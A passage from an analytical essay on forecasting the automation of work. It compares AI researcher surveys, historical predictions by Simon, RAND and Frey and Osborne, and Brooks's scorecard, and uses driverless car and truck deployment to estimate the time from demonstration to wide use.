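The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts need not mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts assigns most questions to respondents at random. In 2023, 1,714 people forecast when HLMI would arrive and 774 forecast when FAOL would. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations.

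Respondents who were asked about FAOL first estimated when four occupations would become automatable, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last. They had therefore just thought about a job they considered very hard to automate, while respondents who were asked about HLMI had not.

 That difference is the most plausible single cause, and AI Impacts could test it by giving the HLMI group the same warm-up.

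Only the respondents who were asked when HLMI would arrive were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference could explain the 69-year gap between the two groups' forecasts only if many of the other respondents expected a war or a ban to set research back by decades.

Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may think of physical work when they picture a job but not when they picture a task. The jobs that respondents named as the last to become automatable are some evidence against this. Computer and mathematical jobs received the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and the arts, sports and media (39). The building trades are not among the top five. If robots' lack of dexterity had been the main worry, more people would have named plumbers. The AI researchers instead mostly named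 work like their own, perhaps because people know best how hard their own job is.

Respondents may also take "occupation" to include work that a list of tasks leaves out. A plumber, for example, has to decide what to do next, notice that the quote was wrong and take responsibility for a flooded kitchen. AI researchers often use "task" for a narrow exercise with a score, so a respondent could, without contradiction, expect machines to pass every such exercise decades before they could do a whole repair.

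Some respondents probably estimated when AI would be adopted, although the instructions told them not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), contains the same mistake. It describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording. Language models did the primary drafting of the review, and people checked it. Respondents spending a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire could make the same mistake, since they have less time to check than a reviewer does.

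Some respondents do answer carelessly. When the 2023 survey asked how much slower AI would have progressed with half the money or computing power, far more people answered 0% or 100% than expected by Grace and colleagues, who suspected that some had misunderstood the question. But carelessness should scatter the answers to both the HLMI and FAOL questions. It doesn't explain why the forecast for FAOL was more than 50 years later than the one for HLMI in all four rounds.

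Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He worries that readers will otherwise pick the date they like. Of the seven papers he found that cited a date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date. His worry is justified, but pooling is a doubtful solution. If the two groups had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either event. He has only moderate confidence in pooling, and quoting both dates together would solve the same problem.

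Both terms also depend on the last thing that machines learn to do, so neither gives a date for an ordinary job. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that set a lower bar. It defined high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical person. The median answer from the 170 people who replied, out of 549, was 2040, 21 years earlier than the 2016 respondents' date for every task. The gap could come from differences between the two samples as well as from the wording.

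### Who declined, and does it matter?

When 85% or 90% of people ignore a survey, those who answer could easily be unrepresentative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them assumed AI might destroy humanity.

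AI Impacts replies that such refusals are probably few. Its invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar was the same 5%. This is a good answer to Dietterich about risk, but it doesn't show that the same people would have given the same dates.

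The known biases in who responded mostly make the forecast dates later. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies, whose leaders tend to expect fast progress, are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less than they used to. A representative survey might therefore have given a somewhat earlier year for HLMI, but the difference would probably be smaller than the 17 years between the two question formats.

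Sarma and colleagues raise a more basic problem with every method of forecasting general AI. Almost none of the forecasts have come due, so nobody can check whether events that researchers call 50% likely happen half the time. Sarma and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people behind all three saw the same chatbots appear.

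AI Impacts calls the survey answers rough estimates. It argues that governments have to act on some view of the future anyway, so they may as well hear the guesses of many fairly well-informed people. This argument is reasonable for a question such as whether general AI might arrive within twenty years, where nobody has much better evidence.

The argument is much weaker for surgeons and electricians. Anyone can examine how well robots perform in operating rooms and on building sites, so forecasters don't have to rely on guesses from people who have never done these jobs.

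## How did earlier forecasts of this kind turn out?

Some forecasts of automated work are old enough to check. The earliest to give dates for automating whole kinds of work were made in the late 1950s, when large companies were installing their first computers. The boldest of these were about managers.

### No middle managers by 1980

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980's" in Harvard Business Review. They expected computers and mathematical methods to make much of middle managers' work routine. Companies would then make more decisions at the top, and many middle-management jobs would lose status and pay.

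In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker wrote that a number of experts had predicted middle management would disappear by 1980, because computers or top managers would make every decision. He reported that a boom in middle management instead began just as these predictions were spreading and lasted twenty years. In a later essay, *Slimming Management's Midriff*, he wrote that middle management in many companies had grown three or four times faster than sales.

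Drucker made a similar mistake in the 1980s, when he predicted that new technology and new management methods would wipe out many office bureaucracies, according to Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016), which took the story from Harvard Business Review. Between 1983 and 2014, the number of US managers, supervisors and their support staff grew by 90%. *What's the Future of Middle Management?* (Gavett and Sawhney, 2025) reports that middle managers' share of the labor force has also risen, so a growing economy doesn't explain the whole increase.

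These headcounts refute the forecast that middle managers would vanish, but Leavitt and Whisler had mainly forecast a change in what managers do. Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s* still presents their article as an example of forecasting from lasting principles instead of from the newest machines. Leavitt and Whisler gave no way to measure the change, so supporters can cite the software that now sets shifts and approves expenses, and critics the 90%.

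A loose definition can make almost any forecast look correct. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a 1968 opinion piece in *Management Science*, answers yes if automation means systems planning, investing in the latest machines, or using mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. By those definitions, companies had automated management by 1975, even though they had hired more managers.

### Herbert Simon's machines

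Herbert Simon helped found AI research and later won the Nobel prize in economics. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) remarks on how much the two expected to change within about ten years. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by then, but a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the lecture.

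They also made a forecast about management, based on only the previous three years of research. *The Impact of Computers on Management* quotes their claim that this research was about to bring the computer to the "very core of managerial activity", by which they meant judgment, intuition and complex decisions.

Simon's best-known forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. AGIRecord's *simon-1965*, an entry on a website that tracks failed predictions, dates the forecast to 1965 and its deadline to 1985. *This week in The History of AI at AIWS.net* attributes it to Simon's 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision*, which would make the deadline 1980. The forecast failed by either deadline, and both sources may be right about its origin, because his 1965 book reprinted earlier essays.

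But Simon didn't think that firms would hand over every job as soon as machines could do it. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, he asked where people would keep a comparative advantage, meaning the work at which they lose least to machines. Suppose a machine can process 50 invoices in the time a person needs for one, and repair two pipes in the time a person needs for one. It is better at both jobs, but a firm with only a few machines will gain more by giving them the invoices and leaving the pipes to people. (The argument weakens as machines get cheaper, since a firm that can buy as many as it likes doesn't have to choose.)

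Simon thought that people had kept their greatest advantage in flexible problem-solving, in flexible use of their senses and hands, and in walking to wherever those abilities were needed, including over rough ground. Plumbers rely on all of these abilities. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) judged that Simon's 1960 predictions had held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike his better-known ones about AI. Langlois is a sympathetic judge because he built his own theory on the same idea, but he is right about manual work. Although Simon was wrong about when machines would be able to do everything, he was largely right about which work people would still be doing.

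### The RAND panel of 1964

A panel of experts might be expected to forecast better than one confident man like Simon. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) surveyed such panels at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They invited about 150 people, and 82 took part, 35 of them RAND staff. The participants worked in six panels, one of them on automation, over four rounds about two months apart. Each panel returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round, so each forecast reflects about fifteen people's opinions.

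The automation panel's median date for "widespread use of automatic decision making at management level" in industrial and national planning was 1979, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1977 to 1997. The panel also expected automated office work and services to displace a quarter of the existing workforce by 1979 at the latest. A third of its members thought automation would bring social upheaval.

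Gordon and Helmer combined the six panels' answers into descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000. In 1984, machines would translate languages, and automation would extend to "some types of decision making at the management level". By 2000, robots would provide many menial services, and there would be sophisticated machines with high IQs.

The management forecast for 1984 came true, but it was hardly a forecast, since oil refineries were already using computers to plan production in the 1950s. The 1979 version is harder to judge because "widespread" could mean almost anything. Machine translation good enough for everyday use arrived about thirty years late. Robots did very little menial service work in 2000, and the first popular robot vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002. Office software replaced a lot of clerical work, but we can't tell from total employment whether it displaced a quarter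 of the workforce, because displaced people usually find other jobs.

RAND's review of the study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), lists automated translators, artificial organs and oral contraceptives among the many predictions that came true. This scoring is lenient because it ignores whether the events happened anywhere near the forecast dates. Apart from gravity control, the clearest miss in the review was a population forecast that was too low. The panel expected about 8 billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

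The repeated questioning did bring the experts closer together, but their dates also moved a long way. Another panel's median date for the widespread use of drugs that change personality was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds and the panel's membership had changed, so they couldn't say what caused the shift. The middle half of the answers narrowed from a 66-year range to a 20-year one. A reader who saw only the last round would think the experts had a fairly firm opinion, even though the panel's median had moved by 67 years in a few months.

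### Forty-seven percent of American jobs

The most quoted forecast of the last fifteen years is *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). It estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at high risk, meaning a probability above 70%. A presentation by Technequality, a European research project, quotes Frey and Osborne as saying that the jobs could be automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and two decades would run to 2033.

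Frey and Osborne started with a meeting where machine-learning researchers picked the 70 occupations they were most confident about and labeled each one automatable or not. A statistical model then compared the other occupations with those 70 on features from O\*NET such as finger dexterity, cramped working conditions, originality and negotiation. It gave an occupation a high probability of automation if its features resembled those of the jobs labeled automatable.

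For the three kinds of work at issue, the probabilities were:

| Occupation | Probability of computerization |
|---|---|
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 35% |
| Electricians | 15% |
| Chief executives | 1.5% |
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.4% |

The 35% for plumbers measures how closely plumbing resembles, on a handful of features, the jobs that a group of researchers judged automatable in 2013. It is not the share of a plumber's tasks that a machine could do, or the chance that a plumber will be out of work. The model's results also contradicted some of the researchers' own labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model gave restaurant servers a 94% probability of automation, though the researchers had labeled them not automatable. The model gave 59% to managers of transportation, storage and distribution,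 whom the researchers had also labeled not automatable. A model's results can reasonably differ from a few of its labels, but errors this large suggest that the difference between 35% for plumbers and 15% for electricians means very little.

The 47% forecast was about what computers could do, so job growth doesn't show that it failed, though critics often say it does. ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, treats the 47% as a forecast of jobs destroyed. Its *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) points out that the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2023–33* puts job growth over the decade to 2023 at 13.7%. Total employment can also grow while the high-risk jobs shrink.

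It is more useful to compare high-risk jobs with low-risk ones. Wynne and Derr, in *Will AI replace your job?*, did so for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. For each occupation, they took the change in its growth rate between 2003–13 and 2013–23 and found no correlation with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. They also found that the Bureau's errors in projecting each occupation's employment were unrelated to those probabilities. (Wynne and Derr's examples of jobs with a 99% probability include "sewer workers", which would matter for plumbing, but the original entry is for people who sew by hand.)

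Their test could miss real automation. If machines cut an occupation by 20% in each of the two decades, its growth rate would be the same in both. The earlier decade also included a severe recession, so jobs it hit hard may have recovered afterward for reasons unrelated to computers.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared the groups directly and got a different result. Between 2019 and 2024, employment was weaker in occupations with high or moderate risk scores than in low-risk ones, as Frey and Osborne's ranking would predict, while wages rose in all three groups. However, those years include the pandemic, which closed restaurants and shops, where many of the high-risk jobs are. Together, the two studies are consistent with a modest effect but not with the loss of anything like half of all jobs.

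A technical forecast can come true without the expected effect on jobs, at least for a while, as happened with interpreters and translators. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs* summarizes a study by Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who picked 11 occupations that seemed at risk from AI. Employment in them grew by 13.9% on average from 2008 to 2018, and employment of interpreters and translators grew by 49.4%, even though machine translation improved enormously. More recently, *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation has fallen by 20–50% on online freelance markets. Freelance sites are a small part of the labor market, but the drop may mean that translators' jobs are less secure than the growth up to 2018 suggested.

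Official projections, which assume that technology will change at roughly its historical pace, have done fairly well by comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the Bureau was right 86% of the time about whether an occupational group would grow or shrink between 2014 and 2024. But growth was broad in that decade, so a guess that every group would grow would also have been right often.

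Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs has held up worse than their headline estimate. They expected work that depends on creativity, social skills or careful handling of objects to be automated last. Broady and colleagues note that many writing, editing, programming and sales jobs that seemed relatively safe in 2013 are now among the most exposed to AI. The model's probabilities of automation, 1.5% for chief executives and 35% for plumbers, are therefore weak evidence that plumbers' work will be automated first.

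### Scoring forecasts in bulk

Simon's forecast is famous partly because it failed so badly, and people forget dull forecasts that came true. The few well-known cases are therefore a biased sample, and several researchers have tried to collect larger sets of forecasts.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Most of those dates were still in the future and couldn't be checked, so they looked at how far ahead people had placed the event. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and like older forecasts whose dates had already passed. Simon's forecast of twenty years is in the middle of that range. Forecasters may favor twenty years because it is soon enough to be interesting and late enough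 to allow for unforeseen breakthroughs.

That finding is a reason to distrust a forecast of "about twenty years" given without reasoning. It doesn't show that such forecasts are always wrong, because people will presumably still make them when twenty years is the right answer.

Other studies found earlier forecasts to be more accurate. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) rated how far forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of around 2020 had come true, and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did significantly better than those about physical effects on the battlefield. The forecasts in the RAND study show the same split, since translation software arrived decades late but most of the menial robots have not arrived at all.

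Kott and Perconti's good result may not carry over to robot plumbers, because armies pay for many of the technologies that military experts forecast, which helps the forecasts come true. No government has a comparable program to build machines that repair pipes in private houses. Kott was also a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and the paper concludes that such forecasts are useful for planning research of the kind the laboratory does.

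In a 2013 paper, Carie Mullins, Shannon Fye and two colleagues tested whether nine features of past technology forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the method and the length of time ahead made a statistically significant difference. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

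Fye, Mullins and their colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though they couldn't tell why from their data. This finding counts against the idea that robot forecasts are uniquely bad. But researchers can score only forecasts clear enough to check, and Muehlhauser complained that most long-range forecasts aren't. A forecast like "Robots will replace plumbers in the 2040s" would probably have been too vague to include.

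### Brooks marks his own work

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dozens of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight. Unusually, he has reviewed them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that they had held up pretty well after eight years, though he had been a little too optimistic. Many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018.

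By his mid-2026 review, Brooks had scored every prediction dated before 2030, and 19 remained open. He scored seven predictions slightly early because he thought their outcomes were already certain. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was less than 8.5%. Only one of the seven predicted that something would happen by a certain date, and it was wrong. Brooks had expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies in the business has paused its flights for two years and the other is still building a new vehicle.

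Brooks's good record depends a lot on how he worded his predictions. His three tables contain 53 dates. Of these, 36 say "no earlier than" a certain year and six say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Only ten clearly say that something will happen by a certain year. Someone who expected no technological progress at all would get the first two groups, 42 predictions, right. Brooks could fairly reply that his entries contradicted loud promises at the time. His scorecard is good evidence that the promised dates were too early, but weak evidence that he knows when the events will occur.

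He also scores his own predictions, sometimes generously. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success, though he admits that he had no idea it would be them and was lucky with the date. But large language models are deep networks, so it is hard to see how they go beyond deep learning. In early 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that look like what he said would take longer but don't work as their makers had promised, such as taxis that need remote human help. The category is reasonable, but it lets him discount apparent counterexamples. To his credit, his looser definition of a driverless taxi made his own prediction harder to meet.

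The entries closest to manual work concern robots that can get around almost any American home, help old people wash and get out of bed, or carry a parcel from a van into a house. Brooks says nobody has given a solid demonstration of any of these abilities. He predicted that the last two would be deployed no earlier than 2028 and now expects both to take much longer. He thinks his dates for a home robot on sale, 2030 and 2035, may also be too early.

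His largest surprise, by contrast, was how fast use of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, a growth rate of about 38% a year. A physical machine can spread quickly once it works, at least when one company builds it, operates it and supplies about half of the demand. The Falcon 9 is therefore a more encouraging precedent for robots in a company's own warehouses than for robots in other people's homes.

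### Turning a record into a probability

Suppose a forecaster collects ten old forecasts about machines at work and finds that two came true on time. The obvious base rate is 20%, but in a small sample that figure is shaky, and a sample without any successes would imply that success is impossible. A common correction, which the mathematician Laplace devised, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

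estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = (2 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 25%

The answer changes with the reference class, even when the ten forecasts stay the same. All the counts below are invented.

| Reference class | Came true | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts about machines at work | 2 of 10 | 3/12 = 25% |
| Only those about software | 2 of 6 | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| Only those about physical work | 0 of 4 | 1/6 = 17% |
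| All of them, if events up to ten years late count | 5 of 10 | 6/12 = 50% |

A robot plumber could be classed as either software or physical, so its estimate could be 37.5% or 17%. The last row matters just as much, because the chess forecast was right about whether it would happen but wrong about when, so whether it counts as a success depends on whether the reader needs to know the date.

The narrowest class isn't necessarily the best. The formula gives 1/2 when there are no cases, so the 17% depends on the two imaginary forecasts as well as the four real ones. The formula also assumes the cases are independent, but the real ones from the 1950s and 1960s aren't. Simon, Newell and the RAND panel were watching the same early computers, so their shared overconfidence should count for less than several independent failures.

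The old forecasts may not be comparable to current ones, because Simon was extrapolating from a few programs that solved puzzles, while current forecasters can test systems that already write code and hold conversations. Even so, forecasters should still start from a low base rate and raise their estimates for specific reasons, because forecasters in 1957 and 2013 also had reasons to think their moment was special.

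### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI test scores, by contrast, have mostly been too low. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on hard programming problems, which exceeded the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast for 2026 and matched what the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. An earlier paper by the institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other tests, covering competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading long passages.

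The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the best four systems had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no system had solved before. That was a large jump for one system, but a forecaster who missed it had misjudged only a few problems. The results on the other tests are more persuasive because they point the same way.

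If experts underestimated one use of neural networks, they may also be underestimating what the networks can do in robots, which increasingly use the same kind. That might be a reason to expect robot plumbers or surgeons sooner, if software is the main thing holding robots back. Broady and colleagues describe a version of the humanoid robot Atlas that uses a single model for vision, balance and spoken instructions, and that recovers when it drops something, without separate training for each task. They conclude that the gap between robots and people in perception and handling is narrowing.

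However, AI can improve at programming tests much more easily than at repairs. A computer can attempt thousands of problems overnight and find out at once which answers were right, and wrong answers do almost no harm. A robot practicing on pipes needs time and real or well-simulated pipes, and its mistakes can cause flooding. Broady and colleagues also rely mostly on demonstrations. Brooks says the homes in similar videos are really movie sets, with wide, clear walkways and no people around.

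The benchmark forecasts, which predicted progress too late, and the job forecasts, which predicted it too early, also concern different events. The institute asked what score the best system would reach, and only one laboratory has to reach it. Simon's forecast required machines that could do every kind of work, and the predicted end of middle management also required companies to reorganize. Experts can easily be too cautious about test scores and too bold about jobs, and the record suggests that they have been both.

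The benchmark errors are therefore most relevant to managers' desk work. Better evidence for plumbing would be robots mastering a physical task in real homes or hospitals well before forecasters expected. So far, they have not done this with any of the three household abilities that Brooks has followed since 2018.

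## What do driverless vehicles show about the time from demonstration to wide use?

Driving is the everyday physical work that machines have come closest to taking over. Companies have invested tens of billions of dollars in driverless vehicles, and almost every stage took longer than their executives publicly predicted.

### From an empty motorway to a paid ride

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, ran a van that steered itself along more than 20 kilometers of empty German motorway at up to 96 km/h. Cameras followed the lane markings, and computers in the back worked the steering, throttle and brakes. In 1995 one of his later cars drove from Munich to Denmark among other vehicles, but a person had to step in about every 9 kilometers.

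DARPA, the US military's research agency, then held three races for driverless vehicles. In the 2004 desert race, the best entry got a little over 7 miles into a 142-mile course. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007, six vehicles completed a mock city course on a closed air base, with junctions, parking and other moving cars.

Google hired several of the engineers behind the best entries. In 2012 it released a video of its car, with staff on board, taking Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, to a drive-through restaurant. In 2015 Mahan rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a car without a steering wheel. The industry made most of its boldest promises over the next few years.

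| Who | When | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (Musk) | 2015 | Full autonomy in about two years | Paid rides without a safety monitor began in 2026 |
| Ford | 2016 | Cars without steering wheels, in volume, for ride services by 2021 | Its partner Argo AI shut down in 2022 |
| Lyft | 2016 | Most of its rides in self-driving cars within five years | People still drive nearly all of them |
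| General Motors | 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Its company Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Waymo and Jaguar | 2018 | Up to 20,000 cars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | More than 500,000 trips a week in 2026 |
| Tesla (Musk) | 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Roughly 1,300 in late 2026 |

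Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, began charging passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, with an employee behind the wheel. Deployment began in October 2020, when Waymo opened rides with nobody in the front seats to the general public in an area of about 50 square miles.

How long that took depends on which demonstration starts the clock.

| Demonstration | Year | Years until paid driverless rides (2020) |
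|---|---|---|
| Van on an empty motorway | 1987 | 33 |
| Mock city drive on a closed base | 2007 | 13 |
| Google car with a blind passenger and staff | 2012 | 8 |
| The same passenger alone | 2015 | 5 |

Counting 33 years from the 1987 van is probably unfair, because the van could do little more than follow a lane. The 2007 race is a better starting point, since the cars had to handle most of what happens on a street, though the organizers controlled the traffic. The public still waited five years for a service after a car gave a ride on real streets with nobody at the controls.

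### Where things stand in late 2026

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its growth may be slowing. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used data from the state's regulator to show that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier, but that its third-quarter total was 3% below its second-quarter total.

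Tesla says its robotaxis have covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this includes miles with a human supervisor. Waymo had passed 200 million by August. Tesla's fleet is growing fast, however, which counts against Brooks's prediction that only Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, would matter in the United States. Zoox has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Many of them did not pay, because Zoox did not have permission to charge for rides in its car, which has no steering wheel, until July 2026.

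China has services of similar size. Baidu's Apollo Go gives more than 300,000 rides a week, according to CMC Markets' *BIDU, PONY and WRD*, and Baidu (2026) reports that the service has covered over 240 million driverless kilometers. Its rival Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%*.

These are real businesses, but they carry very few of the world's travelers. Americans make roughly a billion trips a day by all means of transport. Waymo's 500,000 rides a week come to about 71,000 a day, or one trip in 14,000. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, raises the possibility of a higher total, but 4 million a month would still be only one trip in 7,500. So six years after the first paid service, Waymo's share of American trips is around one in 10,000. Even in California, its largest market, Waymo drove only 33.3 million miles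 in the third quarter, about 0.04% of the state's traffic, and nearly half of those miles were empty.

Driverless rides would have to grow about a hundredfold to reach 1% of American trips. That would take four years at the pace of 2024 and 2025, roughly tenfold in two years, and more than eleven years at California's latest rate of 50% a year. Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast closer to the faster of these rates. It has the world's fleet growing from about 7,000 robotaxis in 2025 to about a million in 2030, or about 2.7 times every year. One company has grown that fast from a small base, but a whole industry would also need the factories, depots and permits for a million cars.

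### Trucks

In 2016, AI researchers expected long-distance trucking to be automatable by about 2027. It looked like the easier job because most of it is motorway driving on known routes. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) lists the companies that gave up or scaled back: Waymo and Uber dropped their truck projects, Starsky Robotics and Locomation closed, and Kodiak moved from interstate highways to hauling sand for oil and gas drilling in closed-off areas.

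Aurora, the leader in driverless trucking, began paid driverless freight in Texas in April 2025. Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that its trucks can cover the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours, half the time a lone human driver would need with legally required rest. Early in 2026 Aurora had 30 trucks, 10 of them fully driverless, and expected more than 200 by the end of the year. By early December it had built just over 20 driverless trucks and planned to add 20 a week, according to *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026). Even at that rate, it would finish the year with about 100.

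The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2024, along with several hundred thousand taxi drivers, shuttle drivers and chauffeurs. If each of Aurora's 20 trucks did the work of two people, because it can drive around the clock, they would replace 40 drivers, too few to explain any recent change in truckers' employment.

### What filled the years

Much of the delay came from rare events. Suppose one kind of confusing roadworks turns up once every 100,000 miles (an invented rate). An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in eight years, but Waymo's California fleet would have encountered it 333 times in the third quarter of 2026. A company therefore has to teach the software to recognize the roadworks, and the fix may later fail.

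Waymo has stopped its driverless freeway rides twice since they began. It started them in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). In early November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also lists problems on city streets, including flooded roads, a power cut and school buses with their stop arms out.

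Motorway driving was the first thing Dickmanns's van could do, but 39 years later it is still where regulators trust driverless cars least. Paxton says this is because motorway driving is easy nearly all the time but has far worse failures, since a fast vehicle needs a long distance to stop. A demonstration on a typical stretch doesn't show how a car will handle the worst one, which is what regulators care about. Unlike separate human drivers, a driverless fleet can also fail all at once. On 1 April 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on the streets of Wuhan with passengers trapped inside.

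Companies use people to cover part of this gap. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless cars make money. The current rate looks affordable. If each call took five minutes (again an invented figure), the calls would fill about 147 hours a day, or 18 eight-hour shifts, for about 44,000 daily rides. Waymo would need more staff than that because many calls come at the same time, but far fewer than one person per car. Dickmanns's 1995 car needed a person to intervene about every six miles, though taking the wheel is a different job from remotely helping a stuck car.

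Waymo also makes a detailed map of an area before it carries passengers there, so it expands area by area. Its Bay Area territory reached 350 square miles in November, according to KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026). That is about a twentieth of the region's land. The expansions are getting larger. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). That is about five times the area of its first driverless service.

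Evidence of safety takes a long time to collect because human drivers rarely kill anyone. If they cause r deaths per mile, the chance that they would cover N miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rN)

A driverless fleet with no deaths has shown with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers only once it has driven so far that they would have had just a 5% chance of avoiding a death. That distance is about three divided by the human death rate per mile. The American rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need roughly 270 million miles without a death. Waymo, the most experienced US company, passed 200 million in 2026. Injuries are much more common, so the evidence on them comes sooner. Waymo's own figure, reported by Potter, is 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The official count points in the same direction. Waymo's reported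 collisions in California, including the slightest contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters on record. Aurora's trucks had driven only 440,000 miles by June 2026. Human drivers would have a better than 99% chance of driving that far without a death, so a clean record over that distance is almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

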